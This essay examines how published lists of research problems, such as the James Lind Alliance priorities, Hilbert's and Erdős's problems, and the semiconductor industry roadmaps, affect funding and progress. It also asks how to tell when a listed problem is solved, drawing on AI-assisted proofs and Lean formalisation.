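The James Lind Alliance's priority lists come with no research budget. As *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* explains, the alliance is a non-profit initiative that brings patients, carers and health professionals together in partnerships to agree on the most important unanswered questions, usually about one condition or type of care. Each partnership publishes a Top 10 and then has to persuade researchers and funders to act on it. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, noted that few studies had examined how partnerships plan for this stage.

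Tatum analysed 525 of these priorities in *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research* and found that 17% had led to funded research, either under way or complete. An average Top 10 therefore produced fewer than two funded questions. The figure was 45% under a broader definition that also counted steps such as a funder's commissioning brief.

Questions near the top of a list were more likely to get funding. So were questions that specified the patients, the treatment, the alternative to compare it with and the outcome to measure. This fits the idea that well-posed problems are easier to act on, and list writers can improve their wording with little effort. But people may find it easiest to write a precise question when a trial is nearly ready to start, in which case precise wording would be a sign of likely funding rather than a cause.

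Tatum compared listed questions only with one another, so it is hard to say whether 17% is a good result. It would be impressive if funders had supported only 5% of similar unlisted questions, but it would show no benefit from listing if they had supported 17% of those too.

There is some reason to expect a low figure even without the lists. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) found that researchers favoured drug trials, while patients, carers and clinicians more often wanted research on other treatments. The partnerships exist to correct this mismatch, so they list questions that researchers have tended to pass over.

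Researchers can complete a far higher share of a list they write themselves. In 2015 a network of children's emergency doctors in the UK and Ireland published research priorities based on 60 questions from its members. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that the network's studies have since addressed most of the initial priorities and helped update national guidelines. It also acknowledges that the professionals involved may have had their own research agendas. The members could plan large studies together around an agreed list, which may have helped them finish the work, but they may also have listed studies they already intended to do.

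### How far a list works without money

NIH is now relying less on targeted calls and more on a list. It had more than 800 active funding calls at the start of 2025 and fewer than 500 at the end (Lorsch 2026, *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape*). Some of the old calls had attracted few or no applications, so offering money for a topic doesn't guarantee that researchers will apply.

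NIH's *Introducing Highlighted Topics* (2025) announced a public list of subjects, each with an expiry date, on which the agency would like to see proposals. By March 2026 the list had more than 30 entries. Scientists apply through the ordinary open competitions, and according to NIH's *Highlighted Topics* page, choosing a listed subject won't affect the review of their application. Individual institutes may still set money aside for a topic or give it priority when they decide what to fund.

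This could have been a good test of a list with little money behind it, but applicants cannot indicate that they are responding to a topic (University of Kentucky, *NIH projects foreign components and NIH highlighted topics*, 2025). Researchers could still compare the text of proposals with the topics, as Mancuso and Broström did in Sweden. If NIH also posted suitable topics in random order, researchers could compare the topics already posted with those still waiting.

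Prestige may have some of the same effects as funding. The research organisation Rethink Priorities reports in a review of the evidence on prizes that topics honoured with recognition prizes since 1970 gained many more publications, citations and new researchers. But these prizes reward work that has already succeeded, which shows newcomers that a topic can produce results, whereas listing an unsolved problem does not.

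The evidence suggests that a list without money has a small effect on established scientists. If it takes a fourfold increase in funding to get one of them to switch from working on one monkey vaccine to another, a published question is unlikely to persuade many to enter a distant subject. A list is more likely to influence people whose work is already close to one of its questions, or funders looking for something to support. None of these studies compared listed questions with similar ones that narrowly missed a list, so the conclusion that the effect is small is an informed guess.

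A young field may respond more strongly, because many of its researchers are students or newcomers without a laboratory to re-equip or a publication record to protect. Myers's estimates come from scientists who had already worked on other topics, so they may be a poor guide to how someone chooses a first topic.

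## How to tell when a listed problem is solved

Tatum found that precisely worded health questions were more likely to get funding, but people must still be able to tell when a funded question has been answered. This is easiest in mathematics, because mathematicians share a standard of proof. If even mathematicians struggle to say which of their listed problems are solved, researchers in a young field should expect more difficulty.

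### Hilbert's criteria and three of his entries

Early in his 1900 lecture, Hilbert said that a good problem should be clear enough to explain to the first person you meet in the street. It should also be hard enough to attract people, but not so inaccessible that their efforts are futile. For a solution, he required that mathematicians be able to show that it is correct in a finite number of steps, starting from exactly stated assumptions. A proof that the task is impossible would also count as an answer.

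Hilbert's tenth problem comes close to meeting all of this. It concerns polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, such as x² + y² = 5, which has the whole-number solution x = 1, y = 2, and x² + y² = 3, which has none. Hilbert asked for a procedure that would decide, in a finite number of steps, whether any given equation of this kind has a whole-number solution. According to the Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026), Yuri Matiyasevich settled the problem in 1970 by proving that no such procedure exists.

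Yet even this entry was only half precise in 1900. Colleagues could have recognised a working procedure by following its steps. It turned out that no such procedure exists, but a proof of that has to cover every possible procedure, and nobody could define "procedure" exactly until Alonzo Church and Alan Turing did so in 1936.

The sixth problem is much vaguer. Hilbert wanted mathematicians to base physics on axioms, starting with probability and mechanics. The Simons Foundation's *Hilbert's 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026) credits Andrey Kolmogorov with settling the part about probability in the early 1930s. In 2025 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma derived the equations of fluid flow from the laws that govern colliding particles. But relativity and quantum theory didn't exist in 1900, so Hilbert couldn't have said what a complete answer would cover, and new physical theories may always extend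 the problem.

The twenty-third problem has no end point. Hilbert asked for further development of the calculus of variations, the branch of mathematics that finds, for example, the slope down which a marble rolls fastest. He thought people had undervalued recent advances in the subject and hoped a place on his list would help.

Most of Hilbert's 23 problems resemble the sixth more than the tenth, in that they have no simple status. In its mid-2026 survey, the Simons Foundation marks seven as resolved and three as unresolved. Of the other 13, it marks five as resolved for some cases, seven as "complicated" and one as too vague.

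That survey and older ones need correcting because they predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released in November 2026. The proof doesn't settle all of Hilbert's eighth problem, which also includes other questions about prime numbers.

An unqualified "resolved" label can also be wrong. In 1908, Josip Plemelj published what people took to be a solution to the twenty-first problem, on differential equations, but Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample in 1990. Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold solved the thirteenth problem, on seventh-degree polynomials, in one sense in 1957. Mathematicians have recently noticed signs that the two men thought Hilbert wanted something more general, and some have gone back to work on the problem.

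### Whether vagueness helped

Jeremy Gray, a historian of mathematics, told the Simons Foundation that if he were Hilbert's lawyer, he would argue that the unclear entries were "vague for a purpose", giving mathematicians room to interpret them in different ways. Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* similarly suggests that the messier problems led mathematicians to work out what the right questions were. It quotes Hilbert's view that it is often impossible to judge a problem's value in advance, because that depends on what science gains from it.

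The twelfth problem gives this defence some support. It asks how to extend a theorem about certain number systems to others. Hilbert's statement contained mistakes that probably delayed progress, yet it gave rise to class field theory, now a branch of number theory. But nobody knows what mathematicians would have achieved with a correct statement. The calculus of variations did advance quickly after 1900, though Hilbert himself said it was already advancing. His reputation may also have persuaded people to develop whatever he wrote into useful mathematics.

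Vague entries did less harm in mathematics than they might in other fields, because mathematicians could check each contribution even when they couldn't tell whether the whole problem was solved. They can agree on whether the derivation in the work on fluids is correct while disagreeing about whether it completes any part of Hilbert's sixth problem. Later researchers can build on the derivation either way.

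### The Millennium statements and their second test

The Clay Mathematics Institute had to define its Millennium problems more precisely, because it needed to know when to pay the prizes. It commissioned experts to write an official description of each problem. The description of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow, sets out four statements and asks for a proof of any one of them. Two say that a smooth flow stays smooth forever, and two say that it can break down. Unlike Hilbert's tenth problem in 1900, the Navier–Stokes problem specified from the start what would count as a solution for either answer.

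Experts might have to argue about whether a proposed solution to the Yang–Mills problem qualifies, even though it is one of the Millennium problems, whose statements the Simons Foundation calls watertight. The problem asks for a mathematically sound version of a theory from particle physics, with properties "at least as strong as" those in earlier work that the problem's description cites.

Even a clear problem statement doesn't specify what people want besides a correct proof. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as computer code. He considered the written-out version, which was more than 250,000 pages long, too unreadable to post. He wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and that he intended to understand it and explain it properly.

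The Clay Mathematics Institute responded that its prize rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It expects that getting from the verified proof to human understanding will be arduous. The hypothesis has therefore met the requirement for correctness but not yet the one for broad acceptance. People who write lists in other fields may also have to decide whether a checked answer is enough. It is enough if they want to know whether something is true, but if they hoped the search would produce new ideas, they also need someone to explain the answer.

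### What "open" means in the Erdős database

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, at first for his own use. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom often had to work out the most sensible version of a problem that Erdős had left ambiguous. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

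An Erdős problem listed as open may already have a published solution. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a rough definition of "open", which is that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Problem 333 was still marked open in December 2025, although Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. Two mathematicians had answered problem 1089 in a passing remark in 1981, apparently without knowing that it was an Erdős problem. A counterexample to problem 707 had appeared in print decades before Erdős posed the problem.

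Feng and colleagues also measured how often a correct answer fails to address the question. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini model, on all 700 problems then marked open. The system's checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians marked 200 of these as right or wrong and judged the other 12 ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

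Of the 200 answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But only 13 of the 63 addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50, or 79% of the correct answers, answered a different question and were often trivial.

The 79% figure doesn't measure how many of the problems are badly worded. Most of the misses happened because the researchers hadn't given Aletheia the conventions explained on Bloom's site, so it misinterpreted a technical term. A misreading also tends to make a problem easier, so a system that can solve only easy problems will solve a disproportionate number of misread ones. The 50 misses are about 7% of all 700 entries. Faulty wording caused only some of them, though some of the problems that Aletheia couldn't solve may also be badly worded.

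The slowest part of Feng and colleagues' work, slower than checking the proofs, was finding out whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. As they did so, their count of new solutions fell from nine to five, and the other eight of the 13 turned out to be in print already. AI systems have since solved much harder Erdős problems, including the famous unit distance problem in May 2026, but mathematicians still need to know what question was intended.

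### Two problems that needed repair

Problem 75 shows how an error can survive careful copying. It concerns the chromatic number of a graph, a network of points and links. This is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the points so that no two linked points share a colour. Erdős asked whether there is a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, an infinity larger than that of the whole numbers, whose finite parts all contain large sets of points with no links between them.

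Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial answer to the question as listed on Bloom's site. Outside experts then told the researchers that the question omitted the condition that the graph have only ℵ₁ points, which makes it harder to build. The site had accurately copied a 1995 paper in which Erdős left the condition out, although he had stated the problem correctly in two other papers.

The difficulty with problem 728 was deciding what the question should be. The notation a! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly. Without a further condition, the question is trivial, because if n equals b, both products are the same and the gap equals a, which can be as large as you like. One way to exclude such cases is to require both a and b to be smaller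 than n by at least some fixed proportion.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes a proof that Kevin Barreto, a student, announced on 4 January 2026. He had used GPT-5.2 Pro to produce the argument and Aristotle, another AI system, to turn it into a form a computer could check. The proof settled one version of the problem, but the site's wording was too vague to show whether that version was the right one. People on the site's forum discussed the proof and agreed that the result was only partial.

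The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to solve the version the forum had settled on, and by 6 January he had a complete, checked proof. The proof shows that, for any two different positive constants, the gap lies between those two multiples of log n in infinitely many examples. Forum members then looked for an earlier solution and found none.

The forum in effect carried out the test Wentworth had imagined, which was to ask researchers whether a proposed solution solves the problem. It worked quickly because the participants shared enough background to recognise a trivial version and reject it. They also had a concrete proof to examine, which made the gap in the wording easier to see. Although the problem had been in print for decades, no one had to decide exactly what it meant until someone attempted a solution.

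### What a formal statement can and can't fix

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Once they have written a conjecture in Lean, they don't need to argue about whether a proof establishes that statement.

The Riemann hypothesis was formally stated in Lean before it was proved. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the statement to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. When Alpöge released his proof, 17 million lines of code, in November 2026, nobody could suspect him of adjusting the statement to suit it.

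The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day later, after four checks. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the proof's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separate programs then checked the proof, and two of those programs have been formally proved never to accept an invalid proof. Computers did nearly all the work in the last three checks, but the first depended on people reading a definition and agreeing that it matched what mathematicians meant.

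People can easily overlook that first step. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) looked at 290 theorems that came with code and found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could still have assumed that a computer had checked the main result.

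Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Solvers to Research* that a formal version of a problem can compile, and even have a valid proof, while meaning something different from the original. Even a perfect translation would not have helped with Problem 75, because it would have preserved Erdős's mistake in the 1995 wording. Lean also cannot show whether someone has already published the answer.

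With enough care, though, people can write problem lists whose solutions a computer can check. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose difficult and interesting problems that were open in August 2026, and the research group Epoch AI turned them into a benchmark of 68 formal conjectures. It took 50 of the formal statements from an existing library. An automated system wrote statements for the 17 problems that had none, and Bloom checked each one against the original. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68.

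Mathematicians had to restate some problems to write them in the proof-checking language Lean. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks for the fewest colours needed to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. They turned it into three conjectures, one for each number that might still be the answer. They could do this because they already had exact definitions of a plane, a distance and a colouring. They have no comparable way to write "put physics on a foundation of axioms" in Lean.

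### Artificial life's fourteen problems

Researchers in artificial life study living systems by trying to build them in software, robots or chemistry. The field took its name in the late 1980s and was still young when Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues (2000) published *Open Problems in Artificial Life*, a list of 14 grand challenges. They grouped the challenges under three broad questions: how life arises from non-living matter, what living systems can and can't do, and how life relates to minds, machines and culture.

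One of the clearest entries is to simulate a single-celled organism over its entire life cycle. *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr et al., 2012) describes a computer model of the life cycle of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with very few genes. It combines 28 smaller models, each covering a different process in the cell. Biologists could accept every result in the paper and still disagree about whether it solved the problem, because they differ on how much detail a simulation needs. Some might object that some of the data came from other species, or that a true simulation should start from the chemistry rather than from 28 separate models.

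Other entries depend on ideas that the field was still trying to define. One is to determine what is inevitable in open-ended evolution, which roughly means evolution that keeps producing new things instead of settling down. Participants in a York workshop on the subject concluded that there is more than one interesting kind (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, *Open-Ended Evolution*, 2016). They also wanted researchers to separate the signs of open-ended evolution from the mechanisms that might cause it.

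This was useful progress, and it resembles what Gray says mathematicians did with Hilbert's vaguer entries. But fifteen years of work had divided the question into several without answering any of them conclusively. Mathematicians proved theorems when they divided up the sixth problem, while artificial life researchers produced simulations and could still disagree about what each one showed. AI safety researchers have similar disputes about their own problems.

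### When precision comes too early

Herbert Simon, who studied how people and computers solve problems, gave reasons in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) to be cautious about the obvious remedy of defining every term before publishing the list. In his account, a well-structured problem has a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply that test. It also has a clear starting point and a known set of possible moves. An ill-structured problem lacks some of these.

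Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The architect starts with no complete test for a good design and no list of all possible designs. Working on one part, such as the heating, brings further requirements to mind, and the architect gradually turns the job into smaller problems that have clear tests. Simon thought people spend much of their effort structuring problems and only a fraction solving them afterwards. He also saw a danger in dividing the work this way, because a solution to one part can spoil another.

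On this view, research often produces the precise success criterion. Hilbert's tenth problem fits this view. If Hilbert had defined "procedure" in 1900, he might well have chosen a narrower definition than the one mathematicians adopted in 1936. Someone could then have proved that no procedure of that narrow kind existed, and the list would have shown the problem as solved while the interesting question remained open.

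In the 1990s, Bedau and Norman Packard gave artificial life researchers an exact target for one of their vaguest goals by developing statistics to measure whether evolution in a system keeps producing new adaptations. They tracked how long components such as genes persisted, and compared this with a version of the system in which selection was random. By this test, the fossil record showed unbounded evolution, but the artificial systems of the time did not.

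Within a few years, Alastair Channon reported in *Passing the ALife Test* (2001) that Geb, a simulated world of evolving creatures, was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test. He argued that the sensible next step was to look for weaknesses in the test, and he described two. He did not conclude that he had recreated the open-endedness of life on Earth.

The test was still useful, because Channon could find its weaknesses only by passing it. Similarly, the forum settled the wording of problem 728 only once it had a proof to judge. An early criterion does little damage if researchers treat it as provisional. The risk grows when prestige or money depends on the criterion, because someone who has just earned credit for passing a test has little reason to explain its flaws.

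## Whether the target holds still

An exact success criterion is of little use if the goal stops mattering before anyone meets it. A problem on a plain list can often wait. Mathematicians took 70 years to settle Hilbert's tenth problem, and it was still worth settling in 1970. A roadmap allows less delay, because each organisation that follows it invests on the assumption that the others will finish their parts on time.

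Suppose a company needs seven years to develop a machine for printing circuits onto chips. To sell it in 2001, the company has to start in 1994, when it can only estimate how fine the circuits of 2001 will be. If the chip makers change direction in 1998, the company may find no buyers, however well the machine works. Planners can therefore set useful dates only if they know years ahead what each part will have to do. Chip makers managed this for more than two decades, though much better for some targets than for others.

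### A rule for shrinking transistors

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a computer chip was doubling about every year. In 1975 he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years. People call this trend Moore's law, although no law of nature guarantees it.

In *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, Kyu traces the trend's predictability to a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues published in 1974. Suppose engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor k. Then k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, and each switches k times as fast and uses 1/k² of the power, so the chip gets no hotter. If k is √2 (about 1.4), the number of transistors doubles.

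With this rule, planners could calculate the sizes and voltages that a future generation of chips would need. They also understood the physics well enough to predict roughly when existing manufacturing methods would fail. The goal stayed worth reaching because smaller transistors were cheaper as well as faster. *Measuring Moore's Law* estimates that the cost of making a transistor fell by an average of 20% to 30% a year.

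### How the chip makers planned

American chip makers began to plan together because Japanese companies were overtaking them. In 1987 they set up SEMATECH, a research consortium with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the US government. *International Technology Roadmaps*, an insiders' account by Spencer and Seidel, describes a 1991 workshop where nearly 100 people planned how to produce a particular memory chip by 2000, about a generation ahead of schedule. The industry generally thought it could speed up the technology, but questioned whether doing so would pay.

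In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas, with Moore as chair. They set out what the industry would need for each of five generations of chips, up to 2007, instead of aiming at a single chip. They revised the plan in 1994 and extended it to 2010.

Their common measure was the technology node, a generation of manufacturing named after the size of the smallest feature on the chip. These were some of the main targets in 1994:

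| Year of first shipment | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature, in micrometres | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Bits per memory chip | 64 million | 256 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 16 billion | 64 billion |

Working groups turned each column into requirements for their own part of the process, such as printing the circuits, wiring them or packaging the finished chip. In 1992 they also divided up the budget for processing a given area of silicon, allotting 35% to printing and 25% to metal layers and etching. A printing machine that was precise enough but too expensive would therefore miss its target.

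The planners then looked for the pieces of technology most likely to hold up the whole schedule, so that companies could put more research into them. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) calls these "showstoppers". Later editions marked them with colours in tables. A white box meant manufacturers already had a solution, yellow meant they knew of one, and red meant nobody did. Engineers called a run of red boxes the "redbrick wall".

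According to Kyu, the planners had a policy of not naming a preferred solution, and they assigned nobody to meet a target. Companies, universities and government laboratories each decided what to fund. A target could therefore stay the same while researchers changed their minds about how to meet it.

### Which forecasts held

The planners updated the roadmap regularly, from 1998 with colleagues from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. They often moved the dates. In 2001 they expected the cell that stores one bit of memory to cover 0.038 square micrometres by 2005. They relaxed this to 0.048 in the 2003 edition and 0.051 in the 2005 edition, then tightened several later targets after a breakthrough.

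Over a longer period, though, their forecast was good. In 2001 they expected the cell to cover 0.0041 square micrometres by 2013, and the figure for that year in the 2013 edition was 0.0047. The forecast was only about 15% off, even though the cell had shrunk to about a twenty-ninth of its 2001 area. Nobody knew in 2001 how to make a cell that small, but by 2007 researchers had found a way, using a radically different transistor structure.

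The planners' forecast of chip speed was far worse. Khan (2017), in *Scaling Moore's Wall*, notes that in 2003 they expected processor speeds to rise from about 3 gigahertz to 53 gigahertz by 2018. Instead, speeds levelled off within a few years because chips were using too much power, and manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip. Dennard's rule had stopped working, partly because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. The same organisation made both forecasts using the same procedure, which suggests that the good one succeeded more because of well-understood physics than because of skilful planning.

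### Whether the roadmap set the pace

In 1992 SEMATECH adopted the goal of cutting the time between nodes from three years to two. Flamm recounts that the planners still used three-year intervals in the 1994 roadmap, but the 0.25-micrometre node arrived a year early. In 1997 they switched to two-year intervals for later nodes.

Prices began to fall faster at around the same time. Flamm uses quality-adjusted prices, which account for improvements in what a chip can do. For microprocessors, the chips that do most of a computer's processing, these prices fell by about 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. Computing power that cost $100 would cost about $13 after four years at the earlier rate and about $2 at the later one.

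Flamm estimates that about half of this fall came from cheaper manufacturing and the rest from better designs and other sources. He attributes between a sixth and a third of the manufacturing half, or 8% to 17% of the whole fall, to the change in interval from three years to two. He thinks this is an underestimate, because smaller transistors also made chips faster, and he calls the effect "significant but not predominant".

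Even this share is due to the two-year interval, which the roadmap may not have caused. In *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, Gargini (2023), who became Intel's director of technology strategy, writes that Intel chose a two-year cycle in 1989, three years before the industry's first 15-year roadmap. He attributes Intel's success to launching new microprocessors more often, and says the company lagged behind others in manufacturing technology throughout the 1990s.

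Competition can also lower prices without a change in technology, by forcing companies to accept smaller profits. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors had shrunk substantially. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, concluded that changes in both markups and costs caused the price swings, and that technology probably did speed up in the mid-1990s. Prices alone therefore exaggerate the acceleration.

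Another reason for caution is that, in Flamm's own figures, the prices of power transistors and rectifiers also fell faster after 1995, by 10 to 12 percentage points a year. These components handle large currents and gain little from the smallest features, so a shorter interval between nodes explains little of the change.

Flamm sees competition and the roadmap as working together. Companies had long planned around Moore's law because each expected its rivals to do the same. Mollick (2006) describes how companies turned the law's predictions into production goals, which strengthened belief in the law. But a new generation of chips needs many suppliers to improve their machines and materials at once, and Flamm argues that explicit coordination helped suppliers do this faster.

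Once companies had sped up, none wanted to be the first to slow down. The planners repeatedly scheduled a return to three-year intervals, but companies kept to two. Khan found that microprocessor makers shrank one key dimension of the transistor faster than every published projection. Companies seem to have treated the roadmap's dates as a minimum pace, which the ambitious ones tried to beat.

Intel had a particular interest in that pace because it could follow Moore's law only if other companies developed the materials and equipment it needed. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore and his closest associates set up the roadmaps to control the direction and speed of innovation across the industry, and that they managed them skilfully, which helped Intel dominate until the mid-2010s. This is compatible with Gargini's description of Intel as a laggard, because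 a company that depends on its suppliers can gain from a shared timetable even if rivals reach each node first. Lécuyer's account also implies that the target held still partly because a powerful company wanted it to.

Some of these witnesses helped run what they describe. As an official, Flamm helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies, and Gargini has led work on the roadmaps for years. Kyu concludes that it is hard to show that the roadmap affected the industry's progress. The evidence best supports the modest claim that the roadmap helped suppliers keep up with a pace the leading companies already wanted.

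### Why the roadmap ended

After the mid-2000s, chip makers could still measure transistors the same way, but shrinking them no longer increased speed as much. Smaller transistors also cost more to develop. By 2015 a new factory cost about $14 billion, according to Kyu.

Fewer companies could afford to compete. According to a count Khan cites, the number of companies that both designed chips and made them with the most advanced methods fell from 29 in 2001 to 8 in 2015. The survivors needed a shared plan less. In 2012, for example, Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC bought stakes in ASML, the leading developer of a new kind of printing machine, and concentrated their research money there. Meanwhile, Apple, Google and other large customers started designing chips for their own purposes. A chip designed for one company's software helps mainly that company, whereas an improvement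 in the basic transistor had helped almost everyone.

The planners tried to adapt. From 2005 they distinguished "More Moore" (further progress along the old path) from "More than Moore" (adding functions such as sensors and radio). They also had a growing list of possible replacements for the standard silicon transistor. These directions had no common measure or pace.

The last edition of the international roadmap came out in July 2016. Its main American sponsor, the Semiconductor Industry Association, cited "ever-evolving research needs and technology challenges" and said that it would support research in other ways. Earlier that year, HPCwire's *More Doom and Gloom on Moore's Law…Sort Of* (2016) had relayed a *Nature* report that the new edition would be the first to acknowledge that Moore's law was nearing its end. But HPCwire later reported that the roadmap's writers insisted the law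 would continue in new forms, such as stacked transistors. They did, however, expect ordinary shrinking to stop making economic sense in 2021.

That date now looks too early. In 2023 Gargini still expected better printing machines to keep transistors shrinking beyond 2030. The companies therefore lost their shared interest in the target and stopped planning together while they were still making transistors smaller.

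### After the single trend

The engineers' association IEEE took over the work in May 2016, under the name International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). IEEE's *What is the IRDS?* describes the roadmap as a set of predictions with a 15-year horizon. Its topics include cloud computing, mobile technology and the environmental effects of chip factories. People still use it, and IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* lists an update for 2025. But on some of the old measures, the planners now run out of known solutions sooner. The first memory-cell target without a known solution was 12 years away in the 2001 edition and, according to Kyu, four years away in the 2017 edition.

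Khan studied how well institutions formed around Moore's law coped with its decline. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, which funds university research for the industry, had reorganised its programmes to match the chapters of the 1994 roadmap. Academics cited the roadmap in grant applications, and it drew them towards the industry's most urgent short-term problems. This worked well as long as the industry kept developing in the same direction.

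In 2005 leading American chip makers launched the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative to find a new kind of switch that could replace the standard transistor by about 2020. It received about $20 million a year, a tenth of SEMATECH's original budget. When Khan finished his study in 2017, nobody had found such a switch.

Between 2001 and 2013 the roadmap considered more than 20 candidates, adding some and dropping others as research progressed. The candidates were hard to compare because they relied on different physical effects, many had no working prototype, and the obvious tests covered tasks that suited the existing transistor. The initiative set up a common benchmarking programme in 2009, but the organisers warned that its results had limited accuracy.

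Khan suggests that the institutions may have been unable to meet the challenge. It may also be that no better switch exists, in which case more money would not have helped. Either way, many of the people involved had long experience of writing roadmaps, but they could not plan this search as they had planned the shrinking of the transistor, because they no longer had the measure and the physics that made the earlier dates possible.

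### One genome and many cancers

Two large public missions show the same contrast outside industry. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 to read the full sequence of human DNA. At the start, its planners could describe the end product as about 3 billion chemical letters in the right order. They later set an accuracy standard of no more than one error in 10,000 letters.

Biologists already knew how to read DNA, but their methods were slow and expensive. A better method clearly had to read more letters for less money. In the Human Genome Project, twenty centres in six countries divided up the genome and combined their results. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome faster by a different method. The public project brought its dates forward but kept the same end product, and finished in 2003, two years ahead of its original schedule.

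"Finished" still needed some interpretation, because the sequence lacked about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the methods of the time couldn't handle. But biologists could say where the gaps were, and another group of researchers filled in almost all of them in 2022. The project's wider purpose, better medicine, was much harder to schedule.

The main goal of the War on Cancer was of that kind. It began in December 1971, when President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which gave the US National Cancer Institute more money and authority. Some campaigners had hoped for a cure by 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence, and compared the task to landing on the Moon. But the engineers who planned the Moon landing knew the laws of motion. In 1971 nobody knew what turns a healthy cell cancerous, though many researchers suspected viruses.

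In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal gene in the birds' own cells. Biologists have since found hundreds of human genes that can contribute to cancer when they mutate. They have also divided diseases that once shared a name, such as lung cancer, into types that need different drugs. Researchers now have many goals instead of one, and nobody could have listed most of them in 1971. Tumours can evolve resistance to a drug, so even a successful treatment may create a new problem.

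The National Cancer Act didn't bring the hoped-for cure by a set date, but it wasn't a failure as a way of funding research. The age-adjusted US death rate from cancer rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, although much of the improvement came from a decline in smoking.

### What kept a target still

Four features seem to separate the stable targets from the unstable one:

| Feature | Chip roadmap | Human Genome Project | War on Cancer |
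|---|---|---|---|
| Known science | Yes, until Dennard's rule failed | Yes, though the methods were slow | No, the causes were unclear |
| An agreed measure | Size of the smallest feature | Letters read and rate of errors | Death rates, which combine many diseases |
| Divisible work | By component | By region of the genome | Partly, but the types of cancer kept changing |
| A goal unaffected by the research | Yes for size, but not for cost | Yes | No |

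Known science probably matters most for setting dates. The chip planners could measure both speed and size exactly, but their speed forecast failed when the rule it relied on stopped holding. The death rate from cancer is also an exact measure, but nobody could have used it in 1971 to work out which discovery had to come first.

The features also depend on one another. Chip makers could divide their work because they knew how the parts would fit together. A supplier could develop a printing machine without consulting the people who made the wiring, as long as both worked to the same dimensions. Cancer researchers could also divide their work between laboratories, but they had no comparable way to know that the pieces would add up to a cure.

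Success can undermine a goal even when the goal stays clear, so this remaining feature is easy to overlook. Each generation of smaller transistors made the next one more expensive, until most companies dropped out. By contrast, sequencing one part of the genome didn't change the rest or make it less worth sequencing. AI safety researchers often lack such a stable target because the systems they study keep changing.

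Three cases can't establish that all four features are necessary, especially when everyone already knows how the cases turned out. A field can also spend decades on a clear and stable but poorly chosen target, as critics say AI researchers did with chess.

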